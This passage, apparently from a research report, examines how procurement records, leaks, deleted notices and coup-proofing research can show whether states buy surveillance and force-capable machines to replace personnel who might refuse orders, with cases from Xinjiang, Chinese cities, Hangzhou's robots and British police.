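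The subsidiary that won the Xinjiang projects still maintains police equipment elsewhere in China. In 2024 the Wujin district branch of the Changzhou police agreed to pay it 2.44 million yuan for a year's work on 60 roadside camera checkpoints and 224 simpler ones at housing compounds (Changzhou Public Security Bureau, 2024). The price included fiber-optic links, electricity and replacements for 12 damaged checkpoints. Hikvision's accounts don't list a contract this small separately. If a supplier reports its maintenance income separately, its accounts can show whether it depends on that work, but identifying the police forces that depend on the supplier requires individual contracts.

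### Sustainability reports and sales material

Hikvision promised to "ensure human rights compliance going forward" in its first sustainability report and hired a former US ambassador to review its work in Xinjiang, according to *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM. IPVM had also found a camera listed on Hikvision's Chinese website that could supposedly identify Uyghurs automatically. Hikvision removed the listing after IPVM asked about it. The report was meant to reassure investors and foreign governments, while the listing advertised a feature to Chinese buyers.

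Hikvision (2026) said its report for 2025 marked its eighth year of "transparent sustainability reporting". It rated technological innovation, product safety and quality, and cybersecurity as its three most important topics. A company could report on all three in detail without identifying any police customers.

Companies can be much more open when they are looking for business. In August 2017 a spokesperson for Leon Technology, a police contractor in Xinjiang, called security there a market with "huge and unlimited potential", according to The China Project's *Xinjiang and the global rise of mass surveillance*. The United States later put Leon on its Entity List. A company could benefit from exaggerating its role in Xinjiang before sanctions but had good reason to play it down afterwards, so a drop in such claims is poor evidence of a drop in sales. Forecasts, including the one by the maker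 of Hangzhou's traffic robots, need similar caution.

Sellers tend to answer with advertising even when a government asks the questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. They scored 39 completed questionnaires on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

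The companies were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data, and 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. No company reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not repeat any of the tests.

The interviews help explain why. The coalition of governments behind the questionnaire publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also worried that competitors would use public records requests to learn their methods. Others had built their products on another company's AI model and did not know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are useful for starting a conversation with a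 vendor but a poor substitute for independent testing.

The sample covers products for all kinds of local government work, such as processing building permits, so it doesn't show how police suppliers behave. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process" but didn't describe the review. For a police system, a researcher would need to know who the reviewers were and whether they could stop the system or only record an objection.

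### Sales that appeared only in leaked files

Once reporters have authenticated them, leaked internal files can be more reliable than anything the company chose to publish, because they were not written for the public. However, nobody outside the company checks the files before they leak, and a leaker may select or alter them.

The Associated Press (2025) reported on American technology in Chinese policing. According to its account in The Independent, its sources included more than 20,000 leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, along with over 4,000 procurement records. Reporters tested the leak by looking up phone numbers in it and comparing its contents with public information, according to FIPA's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital*.

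Chinese corporate records showed that Landasoft had been a reseller of i2, IBM's software for police analysis. Leaked emails then showed that IBM's agents in China had sold i2 to the Xinjiang police, according to AP findings published by The Denver Gazette. IBM says it has no record of such sales, cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, and has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The emails and IBM's statement could both be accurate, because a manufacturer that sells through agents may never record the final customer, in which case even a perfect audit of IBM's accounts would not have revealed the sales.

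The case also shows how a supplier can lose the power to refuse. Landasoft copied IBM's i2 software and built it into a system that flagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. By then the police needed consent from Landasoft rather than IBM.

The Chinese firm Geedge Networks advertises network monitoring and cybersecurity tools for companies. But another leak, of more than 100,000 documents that journalists and researchers made public in September 2025, shows that its customers include Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, according to Peymann's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries*. Geedge's equipment can filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, and security agencies can use it to look for people who try to get around the blocks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported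 Along Belt and Road*.

The documents also show tests of new surveillance technology in Xinjiang and other Chinese cities, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). A foreign government that buys Geedge's equipment may need fewer censors of its own. But if the company handles repairs and updates, the buyer depends on technicians in another country whom it cannot command and whose own government might order them to stop.

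## Missing, deleted and secret records

Published records clearly underrepresent purchases in Xinjiang, which makes sales that come to light only through leaks more important. Only 176 of the 76,375 surveillance notices in ChinaFile's dataset, or about 0.2 percent, came from the region, although it has nearly 2 percent of China's population and was expanding surveillance especially fast. At the national rate per person, Xinjiang would have posted about 1,400 notices.

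ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after news reports mentioned them. The count alone can't establish this, because it excludes both notices that officials deleted and notices they never posted. Some provinces post notices much more diligently than others, and ChinaFile didn't search the private bidding websites where Zenz found many of the camp tenders.

Associated Press' *China Tightens Up on Info After Xinjiang Leaks* (2019) reported that the regional government was deleting data and destroying documents after leaks about the camps, citing four people in contact with government employees. Some orders, issued before the news reports, required local officials to burn paper forms that recorded residents' detention status and to keep all information about the camps on databases disconnected from the internet. These accounts are anonymous and concern detention records,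 not tenders, but they make deletion a more plausible explanation for the missing notices.

Officials can also edit a document instead of removing it, a change that anyone who only counts documents would miss. According to *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a 2024 study by the German research institute MERICS, at least three local governments in Xinjiang took down reports containing population data after foreign researchers used the data as evidence of human rights violations. The governments later uploaded the reports again without the sensitive parts.

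### How purchases can rise while notices fall

Statisticians say that data are missing not at random when the absent records differ systematically from those present. This happens with procurement notices when officials withhold them because of what they are buying, and comparisons that work for other gaps then fail. If a server failure destroyed a random tenth of a portal's notices, the count for every kind of purchase would fall by about the same proportion, and comparisons between years would still work. If a province posted few notices of any kind, a researcher could still compare its surveillance notices with its notices for desks and road repairs.

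Imagine a region that makes 1,000 ordinary purchases and 200 sensitive ones in a year. It publishes 90 percent of the ordinary purchases and 20 percent of the sensitive ones. The next year it doubles its sensitive purchases but publishes only 5 percent of them.

| | Purchases made | Share published | Notices visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each year | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Sensitive, first year | 200 | 20% | 40 |
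| Sensitive, second year | 400 | 5% | 20 |

An outside observer would conclude that sensitive purchases had fallen by half. The ordinary notices would give no warning, because 900 of them appear in both years and the portal seems to be working normally. The error follows from a simple relationship:

change in visible notices = change in purchases × change in share published

If purchases double while the share published falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the number of published notices halves (2 × ¼ = ½). Whenever officials cut the share they publish by a larger factor than they increase buying, published notices decline even though purchases are rising.

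A researcher who knew what share of purchases was published could divide the number of visible notices by that share to recover the true total. If the researcher knows only that the share in the second year was between 5 and 20 percent, the 20 visible notices could represent anywhere from 100 to 400 purchases, which ranges from half the first year's total to double it.

Chinese courts also published 63 percent fewer cases in 2022 than in 2020, although prosecutors brought 12 percent more cases in 2022 than in 2017, according to MERICS. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of case, and privacy rules explain part of the fall. Even so, the number of published cases had become a very poor measure of the courts' workload.

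### How access to Chinese records has narrowed

MERICS measured secrecy by looking for gaps in the serial numbers of Chinese policy documents. If numbers 5 and 7 are public and number 6 is not, a document is missing. MERICS found that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 percent of its documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. Publication also declined in four of the six provinces that MERICS checked.

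The same method would work for any police force that numbers its tenders in sequence, though it would show only how many tenders were missing. To find out what the missing policy documents were about, MERICS looked for their titles in other documents that cited them. Tenders sometimes cite other documents too, as the Minhang police did with the city police instruction.

Foreigners have also lost access to company databases, which researchers need to identify a police supplier's owners. Qichacha, a major database, requires users to register with a Chinese phone number, which is hard to get without Chinese identity documents. Its competitor Aiqicha says on its website that it does not currently support access from outside mainland China. MERICS warns that China's amended Anti-Espionage Law appears to target organizations that find ways around such restrictions.

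Many Chinese government websites don't load outside China. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 locations. From Shanghai, 91.3 percent of the sites loaded. About two-thirds loaded from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from each of the other locations.

Deliberate blocking accounts for a minority of the failures. About 8 percent of the sites blocked visitors from the United States, and Brussee estimates that the true figure is about 10 percent, because some requests failed before reaching a block. Between 38 and 40 percent of requests from outside mainland China timed out. Brussee traced one timed-out request to a government department in Shaanxi province and found that it passed back and forth between data centers inside China without arriving. Timeouts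 are more common far from the country's main internet gateways, but they are not widespread in Xinjiang or Tibet, where a policy of secrecy would be most likely to produce them. Poor infrastructure is therefore a better explanation than secrecy for most of the timeouts.

Brussee found no public order to block foreigners, but local officials have an incentive to do it. A government website automatically fails its official inspection if it leaks state secrets, and the inspectors do not test whether it loads abroad. In 2022 the State Council also told officials to prevent leaks "caused by data aggregation", in which someone combines many harmless documents into a revealing picture, as researchers do with procurement records.

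The blocking varies by place and time, which can distort comparisons. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and Henan blocks them from many of its sites, but most provinces block little. Jiangxi blocked all its provincial-level sites in early 2025 and had stopped by November. A researcher collecting tenders from abroad might wrongly conclude that Anhui buys very little or that Jiangxi's purchasing rose sharply when the blocking ended.

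### Gaps in US disclosures

Democracies also withhold records about the use of force. The procurement systems of the United States and the EU have security exemptions, as China's does, and some US government and military websites block visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

US agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The trade publication FedScoop reported that the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. This exemption is public, so readers can tell that the army's entries are missing because it is exempt, whether or not it uses AI.

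Even the inventory's growth is uncertain. Government Executive reports an increase of 105 percent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reports nearly 70 percent. The figures probably differ because agencies added entries to the 2024 inventory after its first release, since a later version contains more than 2,000. Using the first version as the baseline would therefore exaggerate growth.

Gaps are harder to allow for when no rule explains them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 appeared in the public inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security. The legal publication Lawfare reported this from records that advocacy groups obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The same records list 62 active systems at Customs and Border Protection, close to the roughly 60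 it now discloses.

Carelessness could explain some of ICE's gap. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined, and two agencies had listed things that were not AI. But Homeland Security may also be withholding details deliberately. It describes low-risk office tools fully and its surveillance and enforcement systems only minimally, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

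Mobile Fortify lets agents check a person's face or fingerprints against government records. ICE and the border agency have used it since May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. FedScoop reported that the department added it to the inventory only in January 2026, after the news site 404 Media revealed its use. A researcher relying on the inventory would not have known about it for about eight months.

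The inventories still list many uses of AI in policing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 86 uses that support law enforcement at Homeland Security and 170 at the Justice Department.

### When silence is evidence

A gap can sometimes help researchers find what someone is hiding. In 2018 reporters noticed that Baidu Maps, a Chinese mapping service, displayed blank gray tiles over a known camp in Xinjiang at one zoom level. BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) explains how they used these tiles to find other camps. They checked six known camps and found blank tiles at five. A visitor had reported that the sixth was closed.

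Baidu had blanked out 5 million map tiles across Xinjiang. The blank tiles covered most of the camps, but very few of them hid a camp, and some covered power plants, mines and military bases. The reporters narrowed the search to about 50,000 locations near towns and major roads, since a camp needs staff, water and electricity, and began comparing them with recent satellite images. After checking 10,000 locations, they knew what the facilities looked like and where to expect them. They eventually identified 428 sites that looked like prisons or detention centers, and believed that 315 were part of the internment program at the time. They used the blank tiles to decide where to look, and relied on satellite images and witnesses for evidence.

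A missing tender is evidence of a hidden purchase only if it is more likely when there is a hidden purchase than when there isn't one. It means little if the office has never published many tenders. It is more suspicious if a police department stops publishing camera tenders but continues to publish tenders for cars and uniforms. The best evidence of deletion is an archived copy of a notice that disappeared soon after a newspaper wrote about it.

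Most dead links have causes other than censorship. In July 2023 MERICS tested 3,863 links to documents that Chinese official sources had published in 2021. Of these, 78 percent still worked. Only 2 percent led to a working website that had removed the specific document, and some of those documents may have moved elsewhere. Most of the other failures were due to redesigned or inaccessible websites. Treating every dead link as censorship would therefore have been wrong about ten times out of eleven.

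The number of surveillance notices can also fall for innocent reasons. ChinaFile found fewer of them in late 2019 and early 2020, but the total number of notices on the portal also fell, probably in part because of COVID-19. The same comparison would be useful for Xinjiang. If the region also posted very few notices for ordinary purchases, such as desks and road repairs, selective deletion would be a less likely explanation for its low count of 176 surveillance notices.

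Long contracts also reduce the number of tenders. After signing its long-term deal with Hikvision in 2017, Moyu county would have had little reason to issue another tender for cameras in 2018, even if it hid nothing. If a province started buying equipment for all its counties, the counties would seem to have stopped buying it.

Convincing evidence that officials deleted a tender does not show why they did it. They might have been hiding an automated weapon, an inflated price or the location of a camp. Without the specification, a researcher can't tell how many people it takes to operate the equipment or who controls it, so a missing tender is very weak evidence of automation that replaces the need for loyal personnel in particular.

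### Ways to fill the gaps

The simplest remedy is to save notices before they disappear, as ChinaFile did. A researcher who saves every notice on the day it appears and checks a year later which ones are still online can also calculate the share that has disappeared, separately for surveillance and ordinary purchases. This would provide some of the information missing from the invented example, but not the share of purchases that officials never published.

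An archive needs to save attachments as well as notices. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* describes a 2025 announcement about ethics guidelines from China's science ministry that did little more than point to two PDF files. When the researchers tried to retrieve the files, they were no longer on the ministry's site. Losing the attachments to a police tender would be serious, because the annex usually contains the specification. Archives based abroad face the same blocks as foreign researchers. Brussee used the records of the Wayback Machine, a US-based internet archive, to date Anhui's blocking.

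Job notices are harder to keep secret than tenders, because a government can invite one trusted company to supply drones but can't easily recruit tens of thousands of auxiliary police without advertising. This is why Zenz and Leibold could document Xinjiang's hiring even though ChinaFile found so few tenders from the region. A fall in advertised jobs would be harder to interpret, since officials can also delete job notices or recruit by word of mouth.

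Governments cannot delete foreign satellite images, but coverage is patchy. BuzzFeed News could find no public high-resolution image of one county in Xinjiang more recent than 2006, until a satellite company took a new one that showed a large prison. Images are good evidence of walls and watchtowers, but they can't show what software a police station runs or whether an operator has to approve what a machine does.

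### Detecting AI use in official documents

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* tests a method that doesn't depend on purchase records. It looks for signs that officials used language models to write the documents they publish. This could reveal AI that an agency never bought through a tender, such as a free chatbot.

The researchers collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four US sources. They compared documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, with those from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, divided each document into passages and estimated what fraction of the text was AI-generated. The researchers averaged these fractions for each source and year.

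In 2021 every source scored 1 percent or less. By 2026 the Chinese sources averaged 7 percent and the US sources 5 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The table shows the four sources that were clearly above zero and two others.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share of text flagged as AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
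| Cyberspace Administration of China, internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| Military Review, US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| DARPA, US military research agency (news) | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0–0% |

The estimate of zero for the White House science office is much less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling the documents they had, and resampling five documents that all score zero always gives zero. If 45 percent of the office's documents contained AI-generated text, a random set of five would still include none of them about one time in 20.

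In China, AI-written text appeared at two bodies that help make technology policy. In the United States, it was concentrated in publications further from policymaking, such as essays by army officers. But the highest Chinese score came from a newspaper, and ten sources are too few to establish a national difference. Detectors can make mistakes, and writers can evade them by paraphrasing. Pangram helped fund the study, and its detector has had little independent testing in Chinese.

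The result for the US Army's journal suggests that the method could cover some agencies that official inventories leave out. However, none of the ten sources is a police force, and a high score for a police bulletin would show only that someone had used AI to write it. The study suggests using changes in the scores to decide which agencies to examine more closely, including by searching their procurement records.

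## Purchase patterns that would separate replacing loyalty from routine modernization

A researcher who recovered every deleted tender would still have to work out why the state made the purchases. A ruler who wants to replace people who might refuse orders and a police chief who wants newer equipment could both buy drones, command software and a maintenance contract. The two cases should differ in details such as which unit gets the machines, who has to approve the machines' actions, and what happens to the payroll. Research on how rulers protect themselves from their own forces helps identify some of these details.

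### How rulers guard against their own forces

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied these measures in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three regimes gave critical posts to people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also encouraged professional expertise in the army and funded all these measures. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

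A ruler may not have enough trusted people to staff such a system. According to Quinlivan, the United States had slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while a country with an internal conflict might need 20, as Northern Ireland did. Alawites made up about 12 percent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man between 20 and 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 people per 1,000 Syrians.

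Saddam Hussein's own tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, which by the same calculation gives about 0.14 guards per 1,000 Iraqis. Each guard would have had to do the work of 14 officers to match the US level, and more than 140 to match Northern Ireland's.

A ruler in this position has to recruit more widely, which brings in people he trusts less. Machines could be an alternative if they let each trusted guard do the work of many. This is an inference from Quinlivan's arithmetic, which concerns human forces. If it is right, the number of people needed to run each machine is more informative than the machine's price.

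The parallel armed force is the part of coup-proofing most likely to appear in purchase records, because it needs its own weapons. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that counterbalancing means dividing a state's armed power among competing organizations, such as an army and a presidential guard. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

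A guard can also turn on the person it protects. Niger's presidential guard stopped a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration, and overthrew him in July 2023 (ADF, *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards*, 2023). General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the guard both times, and Bazoum's home was inside its base. Guards who live around a leader are well placed to capture him. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that they were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader.

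The unit that receives equipment therefore matters to a researcher as much as the equipment itself. Powell (2017) notes that coup-proofing often weakens regular armies while the ruler's special units stay well armed and well trained. Powell found that, among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavy coup-proofing was associated with more civil war only when the risk of a coup was high. Powell argues that this is because leaders who fear a coup hesitate to send their special units away to fight. A national total for military spending would not show which units a ruler was equipping.

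### Seven patterns in the records

The table lists seven purchase patterns that a researcher could look for, with a rating of how well each one separates automation that replaces loyalty from routine modernization. The ratings are judgments, because there is no set of confirmed cases to measure them from.

| Pattern | Where it would appear | Innocent explanation | Power to separate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
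| Machines that can apply force, not only watch | Specifications, arms transfer records | Keeping officers away from armed suspects | Moderate, but weak if each machine needs its own operator | Inference from the definition |
| Falling numbers of front-line staff | Payrolls, job notices, labor contracts | Budget cuts, trouble recruiting, outsourcing | Weak when staff fall, but a rise is strong evidence against replacement | Inference from the definition |
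| Specifications that drop local approval | Successive specifications, contract changes | Faster response, or approval rules kept in a separate manual | Strong for machines that can use force | Inference from the definition |
| Control assigned to a ruler's guard or a central office | Name of the buyer or end user, lists of authorized users | Bulk buying, coordination in emergencies | Moderate for a guard, weak for a central office | Coup-proofing research for guards, inference for central offices |
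| Operation and maintenance by a narrow or foreign group | Maintenance contracts, reasons for choosing a sole supplier | Rare skills, warranties | Weak | Coup-proofing research on loyal groups, extended by inference to technicians |
| Tools for monitoring officers themselves | Specifications for cameras, phones and activity logs | Handling complaints, collecting evidence, training | Weak | Coup-proofing research |
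| Buying after a refusal or mutiny | Dates of tenders and deliveries | Wartime needs, the budget cycle | Moderate for motive, weak for automation | Coup-proofing research |

All the coup-proofing research behind these ratings concerns forces made up of people, so applying it to purchases of machines is a further inference.

A researcher can conclude little from a machine's ability to use force without knowing how many people have to agree to its use. Suppose a police force replaces 12 officers with 12 net-firing robots. If each robot needs its own operator, 12 people can still refuse to use force. If one operator controls all the robots, only that person can refuse. If the robots fire without approval, nobody on the scene can refuse, although a technician or commander might still be able to stop them.

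The best evidence that a buyer had stopped requiring local approval would be an earlier specification that required an officer to confirm each use of force and a later one that didn't. A single specification with no approval step is much weaker evidence, since the buyer may require approval in its operating rules instead.

A requirement for approval can also be met with little actual review. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. The military stated that analysts verified whether targets met the criteria of international law, but according to investigative reports, they spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. An analyst can still refuse, but has little time or information on which to base a refusal.

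A falling headcount is poor evidence of automation because it has many ordinary causes. A rising headcount is more useful, because it usually means that more people can refuse orders, however many machines the force has bought. The count has to include auxiliaries and contractors and distinguish between kinds of work. If a police force hired hundreds of clerks while halving its riot squads, the total could rise even though fewer people could refuse to confront a crowd.

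Russia's National Guard (Rosgvardia) shows that a ruler can strengthen a guard after a mutiny without automating it. Rosgvardia dates from 2016 and reports directly to President Vladimir Putin. On 4 August 2023, six weeks after the Wagner mercenary group mutinied, Putin signed a law allowing Rosgvardia to have heavy weapons, the Kyiv Independent (2023) reported. Two years later its chief, Viktor Zolotov, said it had brought tanks, self-propelled artillery and rocket launchers into service for the first time, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s National Guard Revives Tank Units, Chief Says* (2025).

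The British defence ministry considered the plan to give Rosgvardia heavy equipment a sign that the Kremlin saw the guard as key to the regime's security. FDD's Long War Journal's *Russia’s National Guard to Get Tanks Following Wagner Mutiny* (2023) gives a second reason, the guard's experience in Ukraine. Both could be right, but neither involves replacing people. Tanks need crews, and Rosgvardia had about 370,000 personnel in January 2024 and Zolotov promised more. The plan matches two patterns in the table, control by a ruler's guard and buying after a mutiny, but the number of people who could refuse orders was growing.

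A purchase by a central office is weaker evidence that a state is replacing loyalty than a purchase by a guard unit. A ministry that buys drones for every city may only be getting a bulk discount, and the city police may still command them. A list of who can give the drones orders would be more informative than the buyer's name on the contract.

**Operation and maintenance.** Automation can shift a ruler's dependence from soldiers to technicians. Kulveit and colleagues describe security forces' ties to the population they come from as one restraint on coercion. Foreign technicians would weaken that restraint because their relatives are unlikely to be in the crowd. So would technicians from the ruler's own family or sect, who would resemble the loyal groups in Quinlivan's study. Still, most maintenance contracts with a single company probably have a more ordinary cause, such as the manufacturer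 being the only source of parts.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. A buyer that drops all but one of its suppliers loses this safeguard, though it may only have wanted a lower price.

**Monitoring officers.** Buying tools to watch officers is weak evidence that a ruler is replacing them, since a ruler who expects to manage without officers has less reason to pay for watching them. It is better evidence that the ruler still depends on officers and worries about their loyalty. It also matters who receives the data, because in the regimes Quinlivan studied, the agencies that monitored the army had their own channels to the leadership. Body-camera footage that goes to a complaints office looks like ordinary discipline, whereas a live feed to an agency that reports to the ruler looks more like coup-proofing.

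*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) compared changes in security forces after failed coups with changes elsewhere. It found a moderate but statistically significant increase in dictators' use of rival forces to counterbalance the military. Rulers are therefore likely to buy weapons for a rival force after a mutiny even if they have no interest in automation.

Who defied the ruler before a purchase also matters. Chinese cities bought facial recognition after public unrest, which suggests that officials feared crowds. Buying armed robots after soldiers had refused to shoot would suggest that a government feared its own soldiers.

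### Combining several patterns

None of these patterns is convincing alone, so a researcher needs a way to combine them. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a pattern is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the pattern if loyalty is being replaced ÷ probability of the pattern under routine modernization

A ratio of 1 means the pattern is equally common in both cases, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The ratio for cameras bought by a city police force is probably close to 1. The further a ratio is above 1, the more the pattern favors replacement.

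In a hypothetical set of 4,000 programs to buy police equipment, 200 (5 percent) would replace people who could refuse orders, and the other 3,800 are routine modernization. A researcher checks the programs for three patterns, one after another.

| | Replacing loyalty | Routine modernization | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 200 | 3,800 | |
| Machines can use force (60% and 20%) | 120 | 760 | 3 |
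| A central office also controls them (50% and 25%) | 60 | 190 | 2 |
| The specification also drops local approval (40% and 10%) | 24 | 19 | 4 |

Forty-three programs show all three patterns, and 24 of them, or about 56 percent, replace loyalty. Odds give the same answer more quickly:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A starting probability (prior) of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 3, 2 and 4 gives 24 to 19, which is again about 56 percent.

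This calculation treats the patterns as independent within each group. It assumes, for example, that routine buyers of machines that use force are no more likely than other routine buyers to drop local approval. But a manufacturer might sell armed robots, a central command platform and software that doesn't require local approval as one package. A police force that chose the package for its price would show all three patterns because of a single decision.

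Suppose that, because of such packages, 60 of the loyalty-replacing programs and 190 of the routine ones show all three patterns. These are 30 percent and 5 percent of their groups, so the joint likelihood ratio is 6 instead of 24. The probability that a program with all three patterns replaces loyalty falls to 60 out of 250, or 24 percent. Treating the three patterns as independent evidence would more than double that estimate.

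The prior matters just as much. If only 1 percent of programs replaced loyalty, a joint ratio of 24 would give a probability of about 20 percent, and a ratio of 6 would give about 6 percent. Nobody knows the true share, so a researcher should show the result for several priors.

The absence of a pattern is also evidence, though usually weaker. In the example, 60 percent of loyalty-replacing programs and 90 percent of routine ones keep local approval. Finding that a program keeps it has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which lowers a prior of 5 percent to 3.4 percent. If only a quarter of all specifications were public, failing to find one that drops local approval would have a ratio of about 0.92 and would lower the prior only to 4.6 percent.

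Another limit is that the method compares only the explanations a researcher has thought of. For example, Rosgvardia's new weapons are more likely if a ruler fears his army than if a police force is modernizing. But they fit a third explanation, that the ruler is guarding against a coup by adding more people, better than they fit automation.

A purchase must meet every part of the definition to count as loyalty-replacing automation, including that it leaves fewer people able to refuse. If reliable records show that the number has grown, the purchase does not qualify, however centralized the control or suspicious the timing.

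### Four cases compared

The next table applies the seven patterns to Xinjiang in 2017, Chinese cities from 2013 to 2019, Hangzhou's traffic robots, and, as a democratic example, a British police force with facial recognition vans. Sania and colleagues report that 13 British forces use such vans, which compare the faces of passers-by with images of suspects in real time.

| Pattern | Xinjiang, 2017 | Chinese cities, 2013–2019 | Hangzhou robots | British police force with vans |
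|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can apply force | None found | No, mostly facial recognition | No | No |
| Falling front-line staff | No, mass hiring | Possibly, but auxiliaries are probably missing from the data | Not shown, officers moved to other work | Unknown |
| Local approval dropped | Partly, software flagged people but police detained them | Unknown | Only for verbal warnings | No, operators have wide discretion |
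| Guard or central office in control | Partly, through a regional data system | Mostly local buyers | City traffic police | No, a local force |
| Narrow or foreign operators | Partly, long contracts with Chinese suppliers | No, more than 1,000 suppliers | Possibly, one manufacturer | Unknown |
| Monitoring of officers | Yes, by one former auxiliary's account | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |
| Bought after a refusal or mutiny | No, after riots and militant attacks | No, after public unrest | None reported | None reported |

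Xinjiang was by far the most repressive of the four cases, but it also has the strongest evidence against loyalty-replacing automation. Zenz and Leibold's article for the Jamestown Foundation reports a quota of six to 30 staff per convenience police station, so 7,500 stations would need between 45,000 and 225,000 people. The purchase patterns measure how much a ruler depends on willing people, and a state with plenty of them can be extremely repressive.

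Control over information in Xinjiang was more centralized than control over force. The police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines personal data from many sources and identifies supposed threats. According to Sania and colleagues, investigators found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain. This left less to the judgment of local officers, but they still had to make the arrests. A researcher looking for a later move toward automation could check whether station staffing fell while the platform stayed in use.

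In the other Chinese cities, the small fall in police recruitment is the only pattern that suggests replacement. If such a fall were twice as likely under replacement as under routine modernization, again using an invented number, a 5 percent prior probability of replacement would rise to 9.5 percent. Even that may be too high, because the hiring data probably omit auxiliaries and the statistical result is weak. According to MIT, the buyers were mostly local bodies such as city police departments. This fits poorly with control in fewer hands.

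Hangzhou's traffic robots now decide whom to warn, but human officers still handle enforcement (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). The robots' maker told Reuters that they had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August 2026 and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 percent, though Reuters could not verify this. If the figures are accurate, the robots can change people's behavior without force.

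The city is still adding machines. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a second model, a humanoid robot, joined patrols at the marathon on 1 November, and that its maker says it can reduce the workload of front-line officers. The traffic police payroll over the next few years would help show whether a lighter workload leads to fewer officers.

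The purchase patterns and a test of civil liberties lead to different judgments of the British vans. Auditors at the University of Essex found that operators had wide freedom to decide when using the technology was proportionate, and that procedures varied between deployments. Sania and colleagues treat this as a weakness in accountability because it makes misuse easier. It also means the system depends on the judgment of many local officers, who could decline to use it. Strict central rules might prevent abuse by individual officers, but would also give those officers less room to refuse.

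None of the four cases includes a machine that uses force, which is an obvious gap in the comparison. A much more worrying record would show a presidential guard buying armed ground robots after a mutiny while its payroll shrank. The specification for the robots would remove the requirement for the unit commander's approval. Each part of that record would have an innocent explanation, but an innocent explanation for all of them together would be hard to find.

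### When control changes after the purchase

All seven patterns depend on documents that describe a purchase or its effects on staff, but software can change who commands a machine without another purchase. Suppose a city buys 40 patrol robots that can fire nets. The specification requires a district commander to approve each shot, so each robot accepts firing orders only from its district commander's account. The city has ten districts, so there are ten commanders who can refuse to approve a shot.

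Two years later, an update replaces the ten accounts with one in the ruler's office. The robots look the same, and the city still owns them. The ten commanders may keep their jobs and still direct routine patrols, so the payroll may not change. But one person can now order all 40 robots to fire, and none of the ten commanders can stop it.

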